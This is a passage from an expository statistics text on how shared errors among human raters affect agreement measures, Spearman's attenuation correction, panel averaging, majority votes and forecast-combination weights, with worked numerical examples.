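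The model describes correlated judgments, not correlated errors, and assumes that the experts are unbiased. Accurate experts will agree to some extent because they are right. The baseball data allow a rough check on how much of the agreement this explains. On average, an expert's estimates correlated at 0.66 with the players' actual values. If two such experts shared only their knowledge of those values, their estimates would correlate at about 0.66², or 0.44. The correlation between experts was higher than that in every group. The comparison already allows for slope errors, so the excess suggests something like a shared item error. The check is rough because 0.66 is an average over all four groups, and the experts in one group may have been more accurate than those in another.

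Raters can make the same error on an item without sharing the same bad habit, because the cues they rely on can be correlated. Long answers, for example, are often fluent and confident as well. If one rater goes by length, another by fluency and a third by confidence, all three will overrate a wrong answer that is long, fluent and confident.

The model with a single s is too simple because raters differ in how much they rely on a cue. If a one-unit increase in irrelevant length adds one point to one rater's score and half a point to another's, length contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 times its variance to the covariance between their scores. If the second rater dislikes long answers, the contribution is negative.

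Data from school tests suggest that scoring accuracy depends more on the answer than on the rater. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 raters who scored answers to English tests in American schools from 0 to 2. Supervisors mixed in answers that experts had already scored, and the raters gave these answers a total of 644,670 scores. Accuracy varied considerably between answers but relatively little between raters.

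Shared item errors would produce that result, but so could noise. The study measured the size of each error and ignored its direction. If half the raters give 0 to an answer worth 1 and the other half give it 2, the average size of the error is the same as if they had all given it 2. But averaging the scores cancels the errors only in the first case.

### Raters on the same schedule

Fatigue and drift don't fit neatly into any of the four parts, because they change with time. They turn the fixed offset a into a + d, where d depends on when the rater scores the item. If two raters score the same items in the same order and drift in the same way, d behaves like a shared item error and adds var(d) to their covariance.

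There is little evidence of a large shared drift. The raters of the American English tests didn't collectively become more or less accurate over time, although individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day. Evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate on average than day-shift raters. Tiredness could explain this, but raters could choose their shift, so less accurate raters may have chosen evenings.

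Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores tests, describes a study of scoring drift between rounds of testing. Raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English, while the results for essays were mixed. The estimated cumulative effect on a student's final result was less than one point on the reported scale.

Raters can also drift in ways that make their errors less alike. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. If harsh raters became more lenient while lenient ones became harsher, their errors moved in opposite directions, which lowers the covariance between a harsh rater's errors and a lenient rater's.

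### How much raters differ in their use of extremes

The slope term raises the average error correlation only if raters lean the same way, and there is good evidence that they vary widely. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting score works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition. The share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, and average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

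These experts had written descriptions of all five levels for each quality, and could look back at reference paintings for each level at any time, to help them use the scale consistently. Part of the spread may come from the paintings, because the experts worked in three panels of five and each panel rated a different category, such as landscapes or figure paintings. But Zhao and colleagues chose good, medium and poor works for every category, so differences between the categories are unlikely to explain a range as wide as 10% to 81%.

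As a rough model, each expert's impressions follow a bell curve centred on 3, and the expert rounds them to the nearest available score. Producing 10% extreme scores would then require a standard deviation of about 0.9, while producing 81% would require about 6.2, nearly seven times as much. The expert at 81% may simply have been sorting the paintings into good and bad, rather than using a stretched five-point scale.

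The experts' rankings of the paintings were much more alike than their use of the scale. Zhao and colleagues compared each expert's ranking, based on these scores, with the panel's consensus and found correlations from 0.71 to 0.87, slightly inflated because each expert was part of that consensus. People can therefore agree fairly well about which painting is better and still use the scale very differently, which is one argument for asking them to compare items in pairs.

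Differences in slope weaken the link between raters' errors. For two raters picked at random from a large pool, the slope term in the error covariance averages ḡ² var(θ), where ḡ is the average slope error in the pool. Differences between raters cancel out of this average but still add to individual raters' error variance. In the earlier example, everyone had a g of −0.3 and the error correlation was 0.26. If half the pool has −0.6 and the other half has 0, the average is still −0.3, so the average covariance stays at 0.09. But the average error variance rises from 0.34 to 0.43, and the ratio of covariance to variance falls to 0.21. If half has −0.3 and the other half has +0.3, the slope errors contribute nothing to the average covariance.

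The average slope error in the painting study can't be determined, because there were no independently correct scores to compare with. It's hard to believe that 81% of the scores should have been a 1 or a 5, so the expert who gave that many almost certainly stretched the scale. The expert at 10% is harder to judge. For colour in flower-and-bird painting, the description of the top score refers to the celebrated painters Yun Shouping and Qi Baishi, and few works may deserve that. If 10% was about right, this expert's slope error was near zero, and so was the slope term for the two experts. If the right share was higher, their slope errors had opposite signs.

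Opposite slopes can also hide shared item errors in the covariance. If one rater has g = −0.3, another has g = +0.3, and their shared item errors have a variance of 0.09, the slope term is −0.09 and the covariance of their errors is zero. Averaging their scores would cancel the slope errors but leave the shared item errors at full size.

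## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Calculating an error correlation requires true scores, and most projects that collect ratings don't have them. These projects usually report agreement instead, which is how closely the raters' scores match one another. Different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same scores.

### Five measures of agreement

In the five-answer table near the start, rater A scored the answers 5, 4, 6, 7 and 3, and rater B scored them 8, 3, 6, 9 and 4.

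Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters score identically. A and B gave the same score to one answer out of five, so their agreement is 20%. They matched on the long, wrong answer, which both overrated by four points.

Cohen's kappa adjusts percent agreement for luck. Two raters who each call 90% of answers acceptable without reading any of them will still match on about 82%. The formula is

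κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share to expect if each rater had handed out the same scores in a random order. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. A and B each used five different scores, three of which they had in common, so p_e is 3 × (1/5 × 1/5) = 0.12 and κ is 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 0.09. This basic version treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 3 and a 9. Weighted versions give credit for near misses.

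Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of each disagreement into account. It also works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical scores, D_o is usually the average squared difference between two scores for the same item. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, regardless of rater or item. For A and B, D_o is 3 and D_e is about 8.56, so α is 0.65.

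The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. The 0.93 for the ears that Hanley's students measured is the "absolute agreement" version of the ICC, whose total variance includes the variance between the students' averages. The "consistency" version leaves that variance out, which raises the figure to 26.00 / 26.97, or 0.96.

Pearson's r is the ordinary correlation between two raters' scores. It is 1 whenever the scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, even if the raters never give the same item the same score.

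The last column of this table shows the results if A and B had both correctly given the long answer a 2 and left their other scores unchanged.

| Measure | Actual scores | Long answer scored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Pearson's r | 0.81 | 0.91 |

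Correcting the shared mistake would cut the error correlation from 0.78 to 0.14, but none of the six agreement figures would fall, and four would rise. The mistake had moved the worst answer to the middle of the range, so raters A and B had smaller differences between answers to agree about.

### Offsets and different slopes

An offset shared by all raters doesn't affect any of these measures. If A and B both added a point to every score, every figure in the table would stay the same.

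Offsets affect measured agreement only when they differ between raters, and then only on some measures. Suppose B had scored each answer one point higher than A. Pearson's r and the consistency ICC would be 1, alpha and the absolute-agreement ICC would be about 0.8, percent agreement would be zero, and kappa would be negative. All of these figures are correct. The extra point matters if the scores themselves need to be right, but not if they are only used to rank the answers.

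Most of the measures also fall when slope errors differ between raters. If one rater scores three answers 2, 5 and 8 and another scores them 4, 5 and 6, r is still 1, but the consistency ICC falls to 0.60, alpha falls to 0.67, and the raters give the same score to only one of the three answers.

The harder question is what happens when raters share a slope error or an item error.

### A shared slope error

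Take two raters with the same slope error g and no shared item error. In the four-part model of the previous section, the correlation between their scores is

r = (1 + g)² var(θ) / [(1 + g)² var(θ) + var(u)]

The next table uses the same variances as before, 1 for the true scores and 0.25 for the noise. Validity is the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores.

| Shared g | Error correlation ρ | Correlation between scores r | √r | Validity |
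|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 / 1.25 = 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| −0.3 | 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.74 ≈ 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| +0.3 | 0.26 | 1.69 / 1.94 ≈ 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The second and third pairs of raters have equally correlated errors. But the pair that compresses the scale agrees less than the raters with independent errors, and the pair that stretches it agrees more.

The raters' scores are related only because both depend on the true score, so r is the product of the two raters' validities. In every row the two raters are equally good, so the square root of r equals the validity. If one rater compresses and the other stretches, r is 0.81 × 0.93, or about 0.76.

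Agreement is therefore a good guide to validity here, although validity isn't the same as accuracy. The raters who stretch the scale have the highest validity and would put the answers in the best order, but their mean square error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for raters who use the scale properly.

These results assume that compression shrinks the differences between answers but not the noise, as when a rater compresses the scale and then misrecords the score. If raters instead form a noisy impression and compress that, the noise shrinks too and r stays at 0.80. Percent agreement would then rise because the scores are closer together. In the extreme case, a panel that gives every answer a 5 has perfect percent agreement, but r and kappa are undefined because both are zero divided by zero.

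### A shared item error

Now take two raters with no slope errors, but with a shared item error of variance 0.5 and private noise of variance 0.5. The true scores still have a variance of 1. Their scores correlate at

r = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75

The square root of 0.75 gives an estimated validity of 0.87, but the real validity is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the raters' errors had been equally large but independent, r would have been 0.50, and its square root would have equaled the real validity. The shared error raised the agreement from 0.50 to 0.75 without making either rater more accurate.

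These raters agree more than the pair who compressed the scale (0.75 against 0.66), but their validity is lower (0.71 against 0.81). A project that kept the pair with higher agreement would therefore keep the less valid pair.

No other measure of agreement would have helped. Suppose a second pair of raters has no shared item errors and a private noise variance of 0.5, and scores answers whose true scores have a variance of 1.5. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the two pairs produce scores with the same averages, the same spread and the same gaps between raters. All five measures use only the scores, so they are the same for both pairs, even though the second pair's validity really is 0.87. Telling the pairs apart requires outside information about the answers, such as gold items.

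The square root of r is still useful as an upper limit on validity if the raters are equally good and each rater's private noise is independent of the true scores and of the other raters' noise. Validity can be much lower than √r, depending on how much of the raters' agreement comes from shared errors.

The same problem arises with labels. Suppose two raters label 100 answers, of which 50 are acceptable and 50 are unacceptable, and each rater mislabels 10 of each kind.

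| Answers that both get wrong | Error correlation ρ | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

Kappa adjusts only for the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label, so it doesn't correct for shared mistakes. If two raters are each 80% accurate and misjudge the same 20 of 100 answers, their matches on those 20 aren't due to chance, and kappa still counts them as agreement.

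Hanley reprints a case from a doctor's 1982 letter to a medical journal. Newspapers and magazines had claimed that Drano, a drain cleaner, would turn a pregnant woman's urine green if the baby was a boy and yellow or amber if it was a girl. The doctor and his colleagues tested 100 women monthly during the last three months of pregnancy. For 79 of them the colour was the same every time, but it predicted the baby's sex correctly for only 37 of the 79. If the colour had been a coin toss each time, all three tests would have matched for only about 25 women. The consistency came either from something stable about each woman other than the baby's sex, or from the testers remembering their earlier readings.

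Shared item errors don't always raise agreement, as A and B's scores show. What matters is whether the errors spread the answers out or bring them closer together:

var(θ + s) = var(θ) + var(s) + 2cov(θ, s)

The true scores have a variance of 6. If the only shared item error is the four points that A and B both added to the long answer, that error has a variance of 2.56. It fell on the worst answer, so the covariance term is −4.8 and the total variance drops to 3.76. Adding the same four points to an answer that was already good would have spread the scores out and raised the agreement.

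Correlated errors can raise or lower agreement, depending on the kind of error, so the level of agreement alone doesn't show whether raters share mistakes.

### Spearman's correction for attenuation

The psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to use agreement to undo the effects of error. Random errors weaken, or attenuate, the correlation between two measured quantities. If someone measures both intelligence and school performance badly, the two will seem less related than they are. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, proposed a correction:

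true correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between the two quantities. The other two terms are reliabilities, each the correlation between repeated measurements of the same quantity. For ratings, that would be the correlation between two raters' scores for the same quality.

Schmidt and Hunter, in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, give an example of correcting correlations for measurement error. Two large studies of the same population measure how perceptual speed is related to general mental ability. One finds a correlation of 0.45 using tests with a reliability of 0.90, and the other finds 0.30 using shorter tests with a reliability of 0.60. Dividing each correlation by the reliability of its tests gives 0.50 in both cases, so the difference in reliability explains the whole difference between the results.

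When Spearman first published the formula, some eminent authorities said it was mathematically wrong. Spearman wrote in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910) that a simpler proof by the statistician Udny Yule settled that question. But Yule's proof also showed what the formula assumes.

The version in Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, starts from two true values, x and y, and adds an error to each, δ to x and ε to y. Multiplying out the observed values gives

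cov(x + δ, y + ε) = cov(x, y) + cov(x, ε) + cov(δ, y) + cov(δ, ε)

Yule assumes that only x and y are correlated, so the last three terms are zero. The errors then increase the variances without changing the covariance, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one. Yule notes that collecting more observations does not reduce this gap.

Measuring everything twice makes it possible to calculate the size of the gap. The covariance between two measurements of x splits up as the covariance between A's and B's scores did earlier, into var(x), two terms that link x to the errors, and cov(δ₁, δ₂), which links the errors to each other. If every term except var(x) is zero, the correlation between the two measurements is the share of their variance that comes from x, which is what the correction needs. The formula works if, among the two true values and four errors, only the true values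 are correlated with each other.

Two raters who share a mistake break this assumption, because cov(δ₁, δ₂) is no longer zero. A halo effect also breaks it when liking an answer's style raises a rater's scores for both accuracy and helpfulness, because the errors in the two scores are then correlated and cov(δ, ε) isn't zero. Raykov, Marcoulides and Patelis (2014), in *The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory*, call the assumption essential to the correction and to several other basic results about tests.

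### Does Spearman's reply work for raters?

By 1910 Spearman's critics had adopted what he called "a more moderate line of resistance". They accepted that the formula held for "accidental" errors, but argued that in psychology the differences between successive measurements often aren't accidental, because people improve with practice and get worse as they tire.

Spearman replied by dividing the variations between measurements into two kinds, and conceded that Yule and the psychologists Clark Wissler and William Brown were right about the regular kind. This concession covers the sort of drift that Egon Pearson later measured in himself, as well as the errors of a rater who becomes harsher with every answer, since those errors aren't accidental.

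Spearman's two kinds of variation, regular and accidental, don't cover a bias that two raters share. Both are differences between one measurement and the next, and a perfectly shared mistake produces no difference. Raters A and B both gave the long answer a 6, so there is no difference between their scores to classify.

Spearman's reply therefore deals with a narrower objection than the one Yule's proof supports. He was answering critics who had raised practice and fatigue, so he can't fairly be blamed for not discussing panels of raters. Anyone who applies his formula to a panel today still needs to answer the wider objection.

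In the second worked case, the correction uses the raters' agreement of 0.75 as the reliability of their scores. Suppose a developer compares those scores with an outcome that is measured without error, correlates at 0.60 with the true quality of the answers, and is unrelated to the raters' shared mistake. The scores correlate at 0.71 with true quality, so the observed correlation will be 0.60 × 0.71, or about 0.42. Dividing by √0.75 raises it to 0.49, which is closer to the true value of 0.60 but still well below it.

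Now suppose the shared mistake is entirely a liking for long answers, that length has nothing to do with quality, and that the developer wants to know how well an automatic score measures quality. If the automatic score is just a word count, its true correlation with quality is zero. Its correlation with the raters' scores, though, is

0.5 / √(0.5 × 2) = 0.50

and the correction turns this into 0.58. The developer would conclude that the word count measures quality fairly well, and that noisy raters had been hiding how good it was.

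Schmidt and Hunter write that with only two variables, measurement error always reduces the observed correlation. That is true under the classical assumptions, but the word count is a counterexample when errors are shared. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* finds that error can either inflate or deflate a correlation, and it gives separate corrections for correlated errors. Those corrections require a figure for the size of the correlated error, which a panel without true scores doesn't have.

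Spearman's formula can also be unstable even when its assumptions hold. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a small simulation that closely met those assumptions and used realistic values from psychological tests. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. A researcher who got 1.72 would know something was wrong, because a correlation can't exceed 1, but the 0.58 for the word count looks reasonable.

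### What low agreement leaves open

Low agreement can also be misleading, because it sometimes reflects the measure more than the raters. A and B have a kappa of 0.09 and an r of 0.81 for the same five pairs of scores. Agreement can also be low on several measures at once, as in a 2026 study, covered later, where raters of model outputs had an r of 0.17 and an alpha near zero. Alpha may be lower than r because the raters have different offsets, which affect alpha but not r.

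Agreement also depends on how much the items vary in quality. Raters with independent errors of variance 0.25 correlate at 0.80 when the true scores have a variance of 1. If the same raters score answers that are all about equally good, with a true variance of 0.1, their correlation drops to 0.1 / 0.35, or 0.29. Their errors are as small as before, but the answers are harder to tell apart, which is likely to happen when a project compares two models of similar quality.

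Kappa can also be low when one label is rare, even if raters agree on most items. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for safety and agree on 90, and each rater calls five of the other ten unsafe. If they agree that 45 answers are safe and 45 are unsafe, kappa is 0.80. If they agree that 88 are safe and only 2 are unsafe, kappa is 0.23, because chance alone would produce about 87 matches. The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe, since the raters agreed on only 2 of the 12 that at least one of them called unsafe. But it doesn't mean that most of their labels were wrong.

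One bad rater can reduce the correlation between two raters to zero. If their errors are independent, the correlation is the product of their validities, so a rater with a validity of 0.9 will have a correlation of zero with someone who guesses. A third rater would help to identify the guesser. If the third rater's validity is also 0.9, the two good raters will correlate at 0.81 with each other and at zero with the guesser. But a rater who disagrees with two others might be the only one who avoided a mistake the other two share.

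It is also tempting to think that raters who disagree a lot must at least be making independent errors. Guessers provide the clearest counterexample. Imagine two people who don't read the answers and pick scores at random around the average, with a variance of 0.25. Their scores are unrelated, so r is zero. But both of them overrate the bad answers and underrate the good ones, and if the true scores have a variance of 1, their error correlation is

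ρ = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80

In the four-part model these guessers have a g of −1, which is compression taken as far as it can go.

Shared item errors can also go unnoticed when agreement is low, because private noise alone could explain the low agreement. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 0.1, the shared item errors 0.2 and the private noise 0.7. The raters then correlate at only r = 0.30. Two thirds of the variance they share is error, and a single rater's validity is 0.32, well below the 0.55 estimated from the square root of r.

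Still, a low r limits how good one rating can be. If two equally good raters correlate at 0.17 and their private noise is independent, neither can have a validity above √0.17, or about 0.41. The average of many such raters could be far more valid, though, if most of their error is private noise.

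## Why adding raters stops helping

Because averaging leaves shared errors in place, they limit how accurate a panel can be, however many people join it.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n raters score the same items, each rater's errors have variance σ², and every pair of raters has error correlation ρ. To get the variance of the sum of their errors, add up the n variances, each equal to σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different raters, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average:

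variance of the average error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the same formula holds with ρ as the average over all pairs.

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as the panel's:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

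For positive ρ, this approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows. The next table uses a ρ of 0.25 and sets σ² to 1.

| Raters | Variance of the average error | Variance if errors were independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |

Going from five raters to twenty costs four times as much and adds the equivalent of one independent rater. If the errors of every pair of raters on a panel had a correlation of 0.78, like those of raters A and B in the five-answer table, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1.3 independent raters. A project might do better to spend the money on rating more items.

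The spread of the raters' scores for one item doesn't reveal their shared errors. It reflects only the errors they don't share, which have variance (1 − ρ)σ². With ρ = 0.25 and σ = 1, someone who calculates the standard error of the average from that spread will get √(0.75/20), or 0.19, for a panel of twenty. The real figure is √0.29, or 0.54. With a hundred raters, the calculated standard error drops to 0.09, but the real one drops only to 0.51.

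Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied decision makers who consult several sources, such as experts, whose errors are correlated. They modeled these errors jointly, focusing on the case where they follow a multivariate normal distribution. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on this number tend to be "remarkably low". With positive dependence, the value of each further source to the decision maker can fall very rapidly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the truth.

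Broomell and Budescu give Clemen and Winkler's result for equal correlations, which is the effective-number formula above, but they describe ρ as the correlation between experts' opinions rather than between their errors. The raters in the previous section had independent errors, but their scores correlated at 0.80. Using 0.80 as ρ would suggest that no panel of them is worth more than 1.25 independent raters, when a panel of ten is actually worth ten.

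The correlation between scores, r, belongs in a similar formula that Broomell and Budescu take from a 1978 paper by Hogarth. It predicts the validity of a panel's average:

validity of the average = average validity of one rater × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)r])

In one study, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, and their forecasts correlated with one another at 0.60 on average. By Hogarth's formula, averaging three of these forecasts would multiply the validity of a single forecast by 1.17, and averaging all thirteen would multiply it by 1.26. Adding more similar colleagues could not raise the multiplier above 1.29.

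### Errors that averaging doesn't touch

Neither formula includes an offset that all raters share. If every rater scores items b points too high, the mean square error of the average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and b² is the same for one rater as for a million, so a panel can have a large effective number and still be far from the truth.

Cattell argued in *On Errors of Observation* (1893) that even the combined personal equations of all astronomers, meaning their individual tendencies to record events early or late, would contain a constant error that no mathematics could remove. Astronomers thought these tendencies would behave like variable errors once they combined several observers. Cattell thought this very unlikely because people perceive and move in ways that are more alike than different. He offered no data on the size of the constant error, but proposed that psychologists measure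 it directly, which for ratings means using gold items.

Cattell also doubted that an error is the sum of many small independent ones, since the small errors "are interdependent and occur in groups". He still used independence as a rough guide, and expected the error in judging a length or a time to grow with the square root of the length or time. When he read the paper to the American Psychological Association in 1892, his colleague Fullerton objected that whatever increased one small error might also increase the next, so the total would grow faster than the square root and closer to direct proportion. The variance formula supports Fullerton's objection, because the standard deviation of a sum of n errors is σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]), which is σ√n when ρ is 0 and σn when ρ is 1.

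### Majority votes

Many rating projects ask each rater for a choice or a label and take the majority answer. The classic argument for using large panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct and that each voter picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

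For three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 0.7, that comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%.

The theorem requires raters' votes on each item to be independent, and they can fail to be even if the raters never communicate. Suppose raters are right with probability 0.8 on 80% of items and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, perhaps because those items include a long but wrong answer. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as if they were right with probability 0.7 on every item. They vote independently within each type of item, but their errors across all items are correlated (ρ = 0.19) because they tend to fail on the same ones.

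| Panel size | 0.7 on every item | 0.8 on most items, 0.3 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 13 | 94% | 81% |
| Very large | nearly 100% | 80% |

Two raters from the mixed case also agree more often, on 66% of items instead of 58%, so agreement again favours the worse group.

With three raters, accuracy differs by only two points, so a small trial might not reveal the difference. As panels grow, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary items and almost certain to be wrong on misleading ones. Accuracy in the mixed case peaks at 80.7% with thirteen raters and then falls towards 80%, because large panels rarely get a misleading item right by luck, as small ones sometimes do.

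A majority vote can be less accurate than one of its members. If each rater is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of items and 0.4 on the other 40%, each is right 70% of the time overall. The majority of three such raters is right 72% of the time, but the majority of a very large panel is right only 60% of the time.

In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (working paper 1991, journal version 1992), Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes and considered how free speech might keep the correlations low. In such extensions, the theorem's conclusion generally still holds if the correlation is below a limit that depends on the model.

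The variance formula gives one such limit. On average, a share p of the panel votes correctly, and that share has variance p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The majority fails only when the share drops to one half or below. A standard inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, restricts how often that can happen whatever the pattern of votes, and it guarantees that the majority beats a single rater if

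ρ + (1 − ρ)/n < [(p − ½)/p]²

For a very large panel with p at 0.7, this means a ρ below about 0.08. The limit is conservative, since the mixed panel had a ρ of 0.19 and its majority still beat a single rater.

Above the limit, knowing ρ isn't enough to predict how well a majority will do. Suppose raters are right with probability 0.95 on 39% of items and 0.54 on the other 61%. Their average accuracy (0.70), their ρ (0.19) and the rate at which two of them agree (66%) are the same as in the mixed case. A panel of three is right only 73% of the time, compared with 76% in the mixed case. But a very large panel would be right on nearly every item, compared with 80% in the mixed case, because raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every item. So a project deciding whether to hire more raters needs to know how often most raters are wrong, which can't be determined from ρ or the effective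 number.

### When correlation does no harm

A majority vote gives the same verdict whether it is 2–1 or 3–0. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time on 1,000 items have uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0). If 50 of their 2–1 votes for the right answer and 50 of their 2–1 votes for the wrong answer became unanimous, their average accuracy and every majority verdict would stay the same, but ρ would rise to 0.16.

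Kaniovski (2008) proves a more general result of this sort, with a family of voting patterns in which correlation does not affect a jury's accuracy. In another of his models, positive correlation lowers accuracy and negative correlation raises it. Enlarging a positively correlated jury in that model can reduce its accuracy up to a certain size, after which adding members improves it. The order was reversed in the mixed example above, where extra raters helped up to thirteen and then did slight harm.

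Negative correlation helps an average because one rater's error tends to offset another's. In the earlier table of slope errors, a rater who compressed the scale and one who stretched it had a ρ of −0.26. Together they are equivalent to 2 / (1 − 0.26), or 2.7, independent raters. Majority votes can benefit even more. If three raters each get a different third of the items wrong, each is right two thirds of the time, but the majority vote is always right.

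Large panels can't gain much from negatively correlated errors. A variance can't be negative, so the average error correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). That allows −0.5 for three raters, as in the example with votes, but only about −0.05 for twenty. If two raters err in opposite directions, a third must err in the same direction as one of them or not err at all.

The evidence on experts is more mixed. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed forecasts by expert panels for which the true values were known. Agreement among the experts did not predict a panel's performance. Dependence between the experts' central estimates worsened statistical accuracy, which tests whether the truth falls inside the stated ranges as often as it should, but reduced the average percentage error. The second result deserves less weight because Cooke also found that a few enormous percentage errors can dominate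 the average.

### Why clever weights can backfire

If all raters have equal error variances and equal correlations, no weighting beats the plain average. But real raters differ, and in principle a project could give less weight to the ones who are inaccurate or who duplicate others' errors. For two raters whose errors have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the weight on A that minimises the error variance is

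w_A = (σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

and B gets the rest. Suppose σ_A is 1 and σ_B is 1.2.

| Error correlation ρ | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | −0.88 |

The negative weights make sense because, when ρ is very high, B's errors look like a magnified copy of A's, so subtracting some of B's score cancels part of A's error. If B's error were always exactly 1.2 times A's, then six times A's score minus five times B's would equal the true score. These two raters, with perfectly correlated errors, would be worth an unlimited number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) show in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results as the errors approach this exact dependence, although they agree that a correlated extra expert usually adds very little.

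Small errors in estimating ρ produce large changes in the weights. A project that estimates ρ at 0.90 from twenty gold items should allow for a true value anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.96. If it uses the weights for 0.95 when the true value is 0.80, the combined score has an error variance of 1.47, compared with 1.09 for the plain average and 1 for A alone.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, saw this happen with real data. They combined quarterly forecasts of American economic growth from four leading econometric models between 1971 and 1982. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. Part of that correlation presumably came from events nobody could have foreseen, which have no close equivalent when people rate a finished text.

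In one case, the four forecasts of growth were 8.5%, 7.4%, 3.3% and 7.6%. Their plain average was 6.7%, close to the actual growth of 6.8%. The supposedly optimal weights, estimated from only five earlier quarters, ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and gave a combined forecast of −9.0%.

That was an extreme example, but the optimal weights also did poorly when Clemen and Winkler estimated them from twenty quarters. The plain average's mean square error was 17.6% lower than theirs, on average, across eight forecasting tasks. Weights based on each model's accuracy that treated the errors as independent did about as well as the plain average, even though the errors were clearly correlated. So did a Bayesian method that pulled the estimated weights towards equality.

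Later work traces the problem to estimating the weights. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error that comes from estimating them with limited data, and their simulations support the common advice to ignore the correlations when choosing weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that estimating the weights can bias the combination even if every forecast is unbiased. According to Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), under the conditions that call for negative weights, a small estimation error can change the weights a lot.

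That advice applies only to choosing the weights. A project still has to account for the correlations when it reports how precise its average is. With the error correlations that Clemen and Winkler found, four equally accurate forecasters would provide only as much information as 1.0 to 1.2 independent ones.

Equal weights also worked well there because the four models were about equally accurate. They work less well when one rater is guessing, but dropping that rater doesn't require precise estimates of every correlation. Weighting a panel of twenty by its error correlations would require enough gold items to estimate 190 correlations, one for each pair.

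## Estimating correlated errors when the truth is unknown

Without gold items, a project can't check its raters as Karl Pearson checked his observers, but statisticians have tried to estimate the size of raters' errors by comparing the raters with one another.

### Three raters and no true scores

When two raters score the same item, subtracting one score from the other removes the true score, because it is part of both. What remains is the difference between their errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of that difference is the sum of the two error variances. Three raters provide three such differences, which is enough to solve for three error variances. For rater 1, the solution is

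var(e₁) = ½[var(x₁ − x₂) + var(x₁ − x₃) − var(x₂ − x₃)]

For instance, if the error variances are 1, 2 and 3, the differences have variances 3, 4 and 5, and the formula gives ½(3 + 4 − 5) = 1.

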